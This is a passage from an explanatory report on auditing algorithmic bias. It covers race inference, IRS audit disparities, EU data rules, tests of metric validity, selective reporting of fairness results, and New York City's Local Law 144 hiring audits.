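Mislabelling shrinks the measured gap because some people labelled Black are White and some labelled White are Black. The average for people labelled Black falls from $2.66 to $2.08 above the true White average, while the average for people labelled White rises to $0.37 above it. The measured gap is therefore $1.71 instead of $2.66.

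The gap with actual premiums was larger because address affects both the label and the premium. White people whom the method labels Black tend to live in areas with more Black residents, where premiums were higher, so the inferred label partly measures the neighbourhood. Adjusting for age, gender and local income, poverty and unemployment reduced the problem, but the gap was still larger with inferred race ($2.27) than with self-reported race ($1.74). This example probably exaggerates the effect of address, because the premiums varied only by postcode area, age and gender.

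In other settings, the error is more often in the opposite direction. McCartan, Fisher and Goldin (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, say that BISG generally understates disparities. Their correction reduced the error in estimates of racial differences in party registration by up to 84%. The correction assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people who share the same race, location and other recorded characteristics.

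A confidence interval doesn't show this bias, so an auditor with millions of records can get a narrow interval around a wrong estimate. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024) found that uncertainty about people's race usually has little effect on the variance of the final estimate.

### US tax audits by race

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race, so Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) used names and addresses to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, they combined these probabilities with data from about 148 million tax returns from 2014 and some 780,000 audits to estimate whether the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often.

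They used these probabilities to calculate two estimates, without assigning anyone a label. For example, suppose two neighbourhoods have equal populations. In the first, each resident has an 80% chance of being Black, and the IRS audits 1.4% of residents. In the second, the figures are 20% and 0.6%.

The probabilistic estimate counts each person partly in both groups. The estimated audit rate is 0.8 × 1.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.76% for others, a gap of 0.48 points. The estimated gap is correct if audit rates depend only on the neighbourhood, but too low if Black residents are audited more than their neighbours.

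The linear estimate is the difference in audit rates divided by the difference in probabilities, or (1.4 − 0.6) ÷ (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.33 points. This estimate is correct if audit rates depend only on race. It is too high if people of the same race are audited more in the first neighbourhood. When both race and neighbourhood raise audit rates in this way, the true gap lies between 0.48 and 1.33 points.

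To check this for real taxpayers, the researchers matched about 2.5 million of them to North Carolina voter records with self-reported race, and found that both conditions held. They estimated that the national audit rate was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points higher for Black taxpayers than for others, or 2.9 to 4.7 times as high.

The range depends on North Carolina being representative of the country, and the researchers could match only 47% of records. But they needed some assumption of this kind, because a more cautious method could not establish which group the IRS audited more. When auditors have to use inferred race, a range checked against real records is much more trustworthy than a single figure.

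To investigate why the gap existed, Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers, because ordinary audits don't show how much tax unaudited people underreported. Among people claiming a tax credit for low- and middle-income workers, the main cause was the choice to look for wrongly claimed credits. When the researchers simulated choosing audits to find the most underreported tax of any kind, Black claimants faced fewer audits than others. Random checks like these are valuable in auditing any system where the truth is known only for the people it selects.

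### When EU law allows sensitive data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. The rule also covers ethnicity inferred from names, because the result is itself information about ethnicity. It does not cover sex or age, so auditors can usually get those data more easily.

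The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a narrow exception that lets the provider of a high-risk system process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. This is allowed only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The provider must secure the data, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

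The exception also bars the provider from passing the data to anyone else, so an outside auditor would probably have to ask the provider to run the calculation and return totals for each group. Zaccour and colleagues' results suggest that such totals can be accurate. The results also give providers good grounds to argue that synthetic data would not be enough.

### Looking for a less discriminatory alternative

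Some audits have to establish whether a better system was possible. In the last step of a US disparate-impact case, the plaintiff has to show that a less discriminatory alternative existed, meaning an equally useful model with a smaller disparity. The obvious way to prove this is to build such a model, but few plaintiffs have the data or computing power, and developers treat their models as trade secrets.

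In *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) propose estimating what the best possible models could achieve. They plot each model's prediction error against its fairness gap, the difference between the groups' average scores. The lowest achievable error at each gap forms a curve called the Pareto frontier. If the employer's model lies well away from the curve, a model with the same error and a smaller gap should exist.

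To find the curve cheaply, the claimant trains small models with different penalties for unequal scores, then extrapolates to the size of the employer's model. The method relies on this formula:

lowest error at gap Δ = C₁ + C₂ ÷ N^C₃ + C₂ ÷ D^C₄ + h(Δ)

N is the number of parameters in the model, D is the number of training examples, and h is a curve with three more constants. A larger model or more training data lowers the whole curve without changing its shape, so an auditor can find the shape by training small models. Suppose the employer's model has an error of 0.40 and a gap of 12 points. If the curve for a model of that size reaches 0.40 at a gap of 5 points, the employer could have reduced the gap by 7 points without increasing the error.

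The formula has seven constants, so fitting it could take as few as seven small models. The claimant would also need test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of N and D, but not the employer's model.

This method is promising but far from ready to be used as evidence in court. Cen and colleagues tested it on 10,000 synthetic records, using 100 penalty settings with three runs each, so their test involved far more than seven models. They varied the size of the model but not the amount of training data. The formula fitted the results well, but it did so with several different sets of constants, so two experts could extrapolate different curves from the same results.

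The researchers describe the method as conservative because the small models a claimant finds are rarely the best possible, but this protects the employer only if the extrapolation is sound. The fairness gap also compares average scores, and narrowing it does not guarantee a smaller gap in selection rates at the employer's cut-off. For now, the most realistic use of the method may be the researchers' suggested fallback of persuading a judge to order the employer to share more data or give access to the model.

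## Testing whether the metric measures what it claims

An auditor with complete data and correct arithmetic can still publish a misleading number, because the metric may not measure its construct, the concept it is meant to represent. Psychologists and education researchers have long tested their measures for this problem, and Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, adapted the tests to algorithms. They distinguish reliability, whether repeating a measurement gives the same result, from validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading the result as a measure of the construct.

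### Six tests

A measure can cover too little of the construct or pick up something unrelated to it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) highlights both threats, and the table lists tests that can reveal these and other faults.

| Test | Question | What the auditor can do | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Does the result stay the same when nothing relevant has changed? | Score the same cases twice, or have two people label them separately | Scores change although the cases have not |
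| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Ask independent experts to compare it with a written definition | Important parts are missing, or some parts don't belong |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other measures of the same construct? | Correlate it with a measure that others have validated | A low correlation that nobody can explain |
| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up something else? | Correlate it with measures of other things, such as writing style | It tracks them about as well as it tracks its own construct |
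| Predictive validity | Does it predict what the construct should affect? | Compare it with outcomes that played no part in calculating it | It predicts little better than chance |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people act on it? | Follow the decisions and the people affected | People suffer harm, or change their behaviour only to score well |

Jacobs and Wallach also include face validity (whether the results look plausible) and hypothesis validity (whether they fit what researchers already believe about the construct). They treat validity as a matter of degree, so an auditor can't record it as a yes or no.

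A reliability test can take very little work. Britain's Universal Credit system calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages received in a one-month period that began when the person applied. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and so receive too little benefit. The developers could have found the error by recalculating the same person's income from several start dates.

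If people label the data, the auditor should check whether they agree. A common statistic is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who agree on 65% of cases, when chance alone would produce 40% agreement, have a kappa of 0.25 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.42. Bandy and a second coder had the same kappa when they separately sorted 12 audit studies by the type of problem investigated. After revising the definitions, they agreed on all 12 studies in a second set.

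A reliable measure can still fail to measure what it claims to. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) warns that when an auditor uses a language model to grade answers, the grades may be very consistent but reward a style of writing rather than quality.

### An interview score, test by test

HireVue developed software that scores recorded job interviews. In *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, Liff, Mondragon and colleagues (2024) tested its scores for 15 competencies, including problem solving and dependability. Four of the five authors worked for HireVue. The software uses only the text of an applicant's answers, and it learned to score them from ratings by trained human evaluators. An auditor might want to use such a score as the record of who was qualified when calculating error rates.

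**Reliability.** The average correlation between scores on two occasions was 0.72. If the scores are normally distributed, about a quarter of the people in the top half on one occasion would be in the bottom half on the other. Such random errors largely average out in comparisons of large groups, but they matter a lot to an individual applicant.

**Content validity.** Fifteen occupational psychologists compared the competencies with the descriptions of work abilities in O*NET, a US database of occupations, and agreed closely about which ones overlapped. This is good evidence that the definitions make sense, but not that a transcript captures the competencies. Liff and colleagues left out tone of voice and facial expression, partly because earlier studies had found larger differences between groups when models used nonverbal behaviour.

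**Convergent validity.** The scores correlated with other measures of the same competency at 0.66 on average. Such results depend on which measure is used for comparison. Liff and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which software built to match interviewers' ratings of personality was twice as accurate as software built to match applicants' ratings of themselves. Agreement with interviewers is also limited evidence, because software trained on human ratings can copy the raters' mistakes. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026) similarly argues that consistency with human ratings doesn't show that a candidate's answer justifies the recommendation.

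**Discriminant validity.** The average correlation between different competencies was 0.58, not much lower than the 0.66 for the same competency. The scores may therefore reflect a general impression, such as how fluently someone answers. Some overlap is natural, since people who solve problems well may also be dependable. Still, an employer has better grounds to say that an applicant interviewed well than to say that she is stronger in problem solving than in dependability.

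**Predictive validity.** Across five organisations, the scores had an average correlation of 0.24 with job performance. The researchers did not adjust this correlation for errors in the performance measures, so the true relationship may be stronger. Again assuming normal distributions, a correlation of 0.24 means that about 58% of people with above-average scores would perform above average, compared with 50% if the scores were useless. That improvement could help an employer with thousands of applicants. But an auditor who used the scores to decide who was an above-average performer would be wrong about 42% of the time, which is far too often for calculating error rates.

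**Consequential validity.** No group scored more than 0.14 standard deviations below its comparison group, but the effect of a gap that size depends on how selective the employer is. If an employer accepts the top half of the higher-scoring group, the same cut-off admits about 44% of the other group, and the impact ratio is 0.89. If the employer accepts only the top 10%, the cut-off admits about 7.8% of the other group, and the ratio falls to 0.78, which fails the four-fifths rule. An auditor therefore can't predict the outcome at a particular employer from a vendor's average alone.

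### Checking the audit itself

An auditor can test the whole procedure on data with a planted bias. Suppose a tool selects half of each group. The auditor changes a fifth of group B's selections to rejections, so its selection rate falls to 40% and the correct impact ratio is 0.80. A colleague who doesn't know about the change then runs the audit. If the auditor repeats this with random samples of 200 people per group, a standard significance test will detect the difference only about half the time, so failing to find a difference with samples of that size is weak evidence that there is none. Running the audit on unaltered data shows how often it raises a false alarm.

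Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested language models that screen CVs by planting differences between CVs. Starting from 186 job adverts, they generated CVs that met each job's requirements, then removed some required qualifications or added preferred ones, so they knew which CV in each pair was better. They also made pairs with equal qualifications but different signs of race and gender. A valid screener should choose the better CV in the unequal pairs and decline to choose in the equal ones.

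Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, chose the better CV 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models did worse when the two CVs were more alike, and they did not reliably decline to choose when candidates were equal. The test does not assume that recruiters' decisions are correct, but it is easier than real hiring, where one applicant may have more experience and the other better skills. Castleman and colleagues say that a high score is necessary but not sufficient for validity in practice.

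Planted changes can also expose faulty software. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined their own procedure for checking AI safety tests, in which they edit the questions and record whether the scores change. For two of the five tests, edits to the answer labels never reached the scoring program, so the scores could not have changed, and a reader would have mistaken this for stability. In another case, the software could read only 44% of a model's answers and counted the rest as wrong. The researchers introduced a further error while making repairs. None of these faults would have been visible in the published figures. The study covered only two models, so it can't show how common such errors are.

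Having a second team repeat an audit is a tougher check. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, 2025) repeated earlier studies of how TikTok chooses videos, using automated accounts that watched and liked videos and followed other accounts. One study's code was missing important parts, and another's was unavailable. The work took about nine person-months.

The original researchers had found that following a creator influenced recommendations most. More than three years later, Mosnar and colleagues found that watching a video for longer had the strongest effect. The algorithm may have changed, or the recommender may never have taken the test accounts' likes and follows into account. When the team requested the accounts' data from TikTok, the records of those actions were missing for most accounts.

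The ranking of user actions by their effect on recommendations also depended on the metric. Watching had the strongest effect when the team compared the videos' hashtags. Another metric treats a fall in the popularity of recommended videos as a sign of personalisation. On that metric, liking or following at random had a large effect, with popularity falling 67%, compared with 18% for the control accounts. Watching random videos for longer seemed to have no effect, since popularity fell 2%, compared with 38% for the controls.

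An easier check is to reanalyse the same data under other reasonable choices. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, did this for 61,440 versions of a model that predicts who has public health insurance. Their metric, which runs from 0 to 1, was the larger of two gaps between racial groups, one in true positive rates and the other in false positive rates. They calculated it in 28 ways for each model, by combining or separating minority groups, keeping or dropping small groups, and using different parts of the population. For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest results differed by at least 0.9, although each model's predictions stayed the same.

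That range probably exaggerates how much careful auditors would disagree. Some of the groups were tiny, and a group with one qualified member can only have a true positive rate of 0 or 1. Simson and colleagues also tested dropping groups, a choice they strongly discourage. An auditor should test only choices that someone could defend, and say which of them would reverse the conclusion.

### Choosing the flattering result

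A company can also use this freedom to make a system look fair. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes how a company might apply one metric to race, sex and age and report only the comparison that the system passes, or try several metrics and report only the most favourable. The article's most famous example is Northpointe's defence of its COMPAS risk score. Calling that fairness hacking seems harsh, because Northpointe argued openly for the measure it preferred. Jacobs and Wallach give a better account, describing its dispute with ProPublica as a disagreement about values that both sides expressed in mathematics.

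Selective choice of data or models is harder to spot. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, trained four types of model on Boston mortgage data and tried to reduce the gap in approval rates between men and women. They did this for ten random splits of the data into training and test sets. Logistic regression was the least fair type on average, with a gap of 20 percentage points, compared with 9 to 11 for the others. But in one split its gap was 6.7 points, the smallest of the four, so a developer who reported only that split could present the least fair type of model as the fairest.

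A developer can publish a misleadingly reassuring result without intending to deceive, because it may stop testing once a result looks good. Suppose a tool has a real disparity that a test on one sample would detect 80% of the time. If the developer tests five independent samples and publishes the best result, the chance that the published test misses the disparity is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

### When the metric becomes a target

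A metric can also lose its value after an auditor validates it, because people start trying to improve the number. Many US school districts used changes in pupils' test scores to judge teachers. Jacobs and Wallach report that this encouraged teachers to teach to the test and schools to manipulate their scores. The measure was unreliable even apart from these incentives, since one respected teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

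The impact ratio has the same weakness. Suppose a tool forwards 250 of 500 applicants from group A and 190 of 500 from group B to a recruiter, for a ratio of 0.76. If the employer adjusts the tool to forward 15 more people from group B, the ratio rises to 0.82 and passes the four-fifths rule. But if the recruiter then rejects all 15, nobody in group B has a better chance of a job. An auditor can detect this by also tracking final hires.

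### Defences and their costs

Auditors and regulators can make selective reporting and gaming harder, but each defence can make results harder to compare.

| Defence | What it helps prevent | Cost in comparability |
|---|---|---|
| Fix metrics and thresholds before testing | Choosing whichever metric the system passes | Correcting a fault in the metric later breaks the link with earlier audits |
| Report every analysis | Hiding unfavourable results | Readers have no single figure to compare unless the auditor names a main one in advance |
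| Hold back the test data | Tuning the system to the test | Outsiders can't repeat the calculation, and different hidden datasets may give different results |
| Change the measures over time | Improving the number but not the system | Figures from different years no longer measure the same thing |

A plan written in advance should also cover what happens if something goes wrong. Li and colleagues dropped a planned human check of their "Construct Sensitivity Ratio". Their plan covered this possibility, so they renamed the metric the "Contrast Selectivity Ratio" and withdrew the validity claims that depended on the check. Advance plans work less well when the analyst has already seen the data, so an auditor should finalize the plan before receiving any results.

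Black and colleagues suggest that regulators could test models on a hypothetical population that the company has not seen. They note that developers have overfitted even to hidden tests, and recommend updating the data regularly or using several test sets. An auditor who changes the test can still compare results over time by running both the old and new tests for one year. If the same system gets an impact ratio of 0.85 on the old test and 0.78 on the new one, a result of 0.80 on the new test the following year suggests an improvement rather than a decline from 0.85.

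### A minimum for routine audits

Few routine audits would have the time and data for full validation. Jacobs and Wallach accept that it can be time-consuming, and Liff and colleagues needed performance data from five organisations. Many people skip validation, and *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review in which slightly under half of the AI benchmarks had no reported validation.

Much of the effort goes into validating the measure, but auditors don't have to repeat that work every time. A vendor, regulator or standards body could publish the evidence once for each type of use, and auditors could rely on it where the tool, population and purpose are similar. They would need to check that similarity, because results can change from one place to another. When Black and colleagues moved one mortgage model from Boston's Suffolk County to a more rural part of the region, its gap in approval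 rates rose from 8.7 to 30.6 percentage points.

A reasonable minimum for each audit would be to:

- state the construct, the proxy and what the proxy leaves out
- repeat the measurement on a second sample, and have two people label some of the same cases if the metric uses human labels
- run the procedure once with a planted disparity and once without
- recalculate the result under a few other defensible choices of data, group and cut-off
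- fix the main metric and threshold in advance, and report every departure from the plan
- say which validity tests nobody has carried out.

With the data already in hand, this would probably take days rather than months. If there are many combinations of choices, testing a small random sample may be enough. When Simson and colleagues analysed a random 1% of their 61,440 model designs, their estimates of how much each design choice mattered had a correlation of 0.996 with those from the full set.

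The last item takes almost no effort. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) checks a measure of gender bias in search rankings against Jacobs and Wallach's list and states that predictive validity can't be properly assessed without a user study. An auditor who can't assess predictive validity can still report that a tool forwards 50% of one group and 38% of another, but should not conclude from those figures that it chooses the right people.

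## When the law names the metric: New York City's hiring audits

New York City gives employers and auditors little choice of metric. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, set out the audit formulas in a 2023 rule. The rule left open which data go into the formulas and what happens if the result is bad.

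### What the auditor has to calculate

If a tool selects or classifies applicants, the auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by comparing it with the most selected group. The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for every combination of the two. The categories come from a federal reporting form with two sexes and seven racial or ethnic groups, so a full audit has 2 + 7 + 14 = 23 impact ratios.

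If the tool gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and treats everyone above it as selected. A group's scoring rate is the share of its members above the median, and the impact ratio compares scoring rates between groups.

The rule includes an example of a tool that screens CVs. In that example, White men had the highest selection rate of the 14 combined groups. The table shows four of the groups.

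| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.88 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

Native American women are the only group below 0.8, and the auditor could leave out their ratio. The rule lets auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary gives a reason and still reports the group's size and selection rate. Because the group has only 17 people, one more selection would raise its ratio to 0.90.

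But a percentage is a poor test of whether a group is too small to measure, and a minimum number of people would work better. In the rule's other example, which has 168 applicants, four Pacific Islander women make up 2.4% of the data, so the auditor has to include them. In an audit of a million applicants, the auditor could leave out a group of 19,000.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. In the second example, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men. The impact ratio is 0.33, but the law would allow the employer to publish that figure and keep using the tool. Other discrimination laws still apply, and a ratio this low could prompt further scrutiny under the four-fifths rule.

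### The trouble with the median

DCWP first proposed comparing groups' average scores, then switched to the median in December 2022. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that neither method reliably detects bias. They work for Holistic AI, which sells these audits.

In one of their examples, both groups' scores follow a bell curve centred on 50, but group B's scores are more spread out. Suppose the standard deviation is 6 for group A and 14 for group B. Half of each group scores above 50, so the legal impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only people who score above 60, it interviews 24% of group B and 5% of group A, a ratio of 0.20. If it rejects only people who score below 40, group B does worse: 76% of its members get through, compared with 95% of group A.

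The problem also occurs in real data. A recruitment company gave Filippi and colleagues the scores of 77,460 candidates from ten models, and the cut-off it used, 50 out of 100. They checked each model for race and for sex, making 20 comparisons. In four of them, whether a group fell below 0.8 depended on whether they used the median or the real cut-off. In three of those four, there was a disparity at the real cut-off that did not appear at the median.

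Filippi and colleagues propose two replacements. One averages the impact ratio over all possible cut-offs, and the other reports the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. Both would help a vendor whose clients use many cut-offs. For a single employer, calculating the ratio at the employer's own cut-off is simpler and more informative.

The city received this criticism before it adopted the rule in April 2023. DCWP's official page for the rule, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023), lists a January comment from Holistic AI warning that the metric could give misleading results when scores cluster at two extremes.

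### Why so few employers published an audit

Five months after enforcement began, 155 students searched for audits as job seekers might. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 18 of the 391 employers they checked had posted an audit, and 13 had posted the notice that tells applicants about the tool.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers in the city can therefore use the same software even though only one of them needs an audit, and outsiders can't tell which. If researchers find no audit for an employer, it may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool is not covered, may have posted the audit somewhere hard to find, or may have done an audit without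 publishing it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because researchers can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

Employers have good reasons to avoid being covered by the law. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, explains in *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes NYC’s AI Bias Audit Law* that a company can properly say it is not covered if human managers play the predominant role in the decision. According to *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024), based on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts, industry lobbying narrowed the law's definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. Publishing a low ratio could also invite a discrimination claim that costs far more than the city's fines of at most $1,500 per violation per day.

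Wright and colleagues found that nearly all the impact ratios in the published audits were above 0.8. These audits are unlikely to be typical, because employers with worse results had more reason not to publish.

### What 116 audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one position as one audit. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

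How common low ratios seem to be depends on what one counts.

| What is counted | Finding |
|---|---|
| Individual ratios, in the 13 different reports that Wright and colleagues collected | 4% were not above 0.8 |
| Sets of results, such as all the race ratios for one tool | 23% included a ratio below 0.8 |
| Whole audits | 53% included a ratio below 0.8 |

These figures are compatible because a full audit has 23 chances to include a low ratio. If each ratio independently had a 4% chance of being low, 61% of full audits would have at least one (1 − 0.96²³). Neither figure measures the share of tools that discriminate. None of the low ratios in the 116 audits came from comparing men and women alone. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of the White rate. The other sets showed no clear pattern.

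54% of audits included an impact ratio above 1, which the legal definition rules out because it divides each group's rate by the highest rate. Gerchick and colleagues traced most of these audits to one firm, DCI Consulting Group, which had combined results in a way that sometimes made a less selected group the comparator. In another audit, the comparator seemed to be the most selected group among those that made up over 2% of the data. Suppose a tool selects 60% of a very small group, 48% of White applicants and 40% of Black applicants. The ratio for Black applicants is 0.67 under the legal definition, but 0.83 if the auditor ignores the small group when choosing the comparator.

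Even a correctly calculated ratio can mislead when being "selected" is a disadvantage. Two of the tools looked for signs of cheating, one by detecting plagiarism and the other by analysing images. A low ratio on these tools means a group is flagged less often than others, so Gerchick and colleagues left them out of their ratio analysis.

The data behind the ratios varied even more than the calculations. Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, 16% used test data and 9% did not make the source clear. The rule allows test data when there are too few real records for a "statistically significant" audit, but DCWP has not defined that phrase or set any standard for the data. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and random scores will show little bias in a large sample, however biased the tool is.

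Auditors who use real records may pool data from several employers and different kinds of job, which can hide disparities, as the pymetrics data showed. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on HireVue's tools that probably included results from the same analyses. A job seeker who reads such a report usually can't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted it.

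Some companies still drew strong conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured biases did not influence its screening features, although the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor that gave pass-or-fail verdicts passed tools even when it did not know the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

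### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several, the people with missing data far outnumbered the rest. The rule requires the auditor to report how many people have missing data but leaves them out of the ratios.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these people could change the results. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom *s* were selected, and *x* more applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between two extremes:

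s ÷ (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (a + x)

At both extremes, all the unknown applicants belong to the group, but the tool rejected them all at the lower extreme and selected them all at the upper one.

Suppose a tool selected 40 of the 100 applicants known to belong to a group, another 50 applicants' group is unknown, and the most selected group has a selection rate of 0.5. The published impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.5 = 0.80. If all 50 belong to the first group and none were selected, its selection rate is 40 ÷ 150, or 0.27. If all 50 belong to it and were selected, the rate is 90 ÷ 150, or 0.60. Dividing these rates by 0.5 gives an impact ratio anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. The ratio can exceed 1 because the calculation still divides by 0.5 even when this group's rate is higher.

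The table compares this with a milder assumption, that unknown applicants are spread across the groups in the same proportions as known ones. It also shows what would happen if the auditor reported how many of the 50 the tool selected.

| What the auditor assumes or knows about the 50 | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 1.20 |
| A fifth belong to the group, matching its share of known applicants | 0.73 | 0.91 |
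| The tool selected 20 of them, but their groups are unknown | 0.62 | 1.00 |

Across the published audits where the researchers could calculate these ranges, 70% of ratios could be below 0.8 under the first assumption and 28% under the milder one. The 70% figure uses the worst case for each group separately, and these cases cannot all be true at once because the same people cannot all belong to every group. The milder assumption is probably wrong too, because people who decline to give their race may differ from those who answer. Neither figure shows how many ratios are actually below 0.8.

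Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing the selection rate of people whose group is unknown (the last row of the table). This is the easiest improvement to make, because employers already know whom their tools selected. DCWP does not allow auditors to fill in missing data by inferring race from names and addresses. This rule avoids the errors that such estimates introduce, but an estimate published separately and labelled as one would give readers more information than a count of missing people alone.

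### Enforcement

DCWP mostly waited for complaints. In June 2025, its commissioner at the time told the City Council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). Mayuga added that the agency had not received a significant number of complaints and would continue to put education first.

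In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached DCWP, which may help explain why the agency heard so few complaints. DCWP had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. DCWP had neither used its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office when judging possible violations.

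The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints correctly, train staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview companies and ask for demonstrations of their tools.

After Mayor Zohran Mamdani took office in January 2026, DCWP's early initiatives dealt with hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). By November the agency had a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. Although hiring tools were not its first priority, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among the new commissioner's areas of focus and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of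 how such tools affect employees.

A better-staffed agency could catch the violations that DCWP missed, but it could not do much about audits that follow the rule and still reveal little, such as those that pool unrelated jobs.

### What a named metric is worth

The law fixed some parts of the metric and left others open.

| Part of the metric | What the rule fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
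| Property | Selection, classification or an above-median score | Results at the employer's real cut-off |
| Unit | The individual applicant | How to count someone who applies several times |
| Population | Real applicants, where there are enough | Which employers, jobs and years to include |
| Comparison | The most selected group | In practice, whether very small groups count |
| Statistic | The impact ratio | Any measure of uncertainty |
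| Threshold | None | What counts as a bad result |

Naming the formula had benefits. The calculation is easy because it needs only counts of applicants and no access to the model. An auditor can't replace it with a more flattering fairness measure. Gerchick and colleagues could combine 116 audits from 11 auditors into one dataset only because the law required the same basic figures in every audit.

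A good impact ratio does not show that a tool chooses suitable people. Employers can also comply without learning anything about their own hiring, by posting a vendor's audit in which their applicants are a small part of the data.

Auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* found it very hard to get data from employers and vendors, and they disagreed about who should count as a legitimate auditor. DCWP does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

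Some employers objected more to the law's other duties than to the metric. In a comment to DCWP, the hospital group NYU Langone Health said it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in one year, and that having to give ten business days' notice before using a tool would prolong staff shortages. Another commenter pointed out that nobody audits people who skim CVs and reject applicants on instinct. That criticism is fair, because employers can avoid the law by giving more weight to human judgement, which may be just as biased.

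Civil rights advocates want a much stronger law. In a paper with four university researchers, Gerchick and a colleague at the American Civil Liberties Union recommend that audit laws cover characteristics such as disability, age and pregnancy. They also want employers to register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, and the agency to publish every audit in one place.

The evidence supports keeping a named metric but defining it in more detail. DCWP could require employers to report impact ratios at the cut-offs they actually use, for each job with enough applicants, along with the selection rate of people whose group is unknown. Employers already have most of this data. The agency could probably make these changes without the City Council, because the law only requires a test for disparate impact and the formulas are in DCWP's own rule.

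## When the provider chooses the metric: bias testing under the EU AI Act

Unlike New York's law, the EU's AI Act sets aims without specifying a formula. It leaves the choice of metric to the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. Article 10 requires the data behind a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The provider must also examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and the provider must state how accurate the system is and which metric it used.

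The methods are supposed to come from harmonised standards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that these standards translate legal requirements into technical specifications. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write them at the Commission's request through a joint committee, JTC 21. Providers don't have to use a harmonised standard, but once the Commission has cited one in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. Other providers have to justify their own methods.

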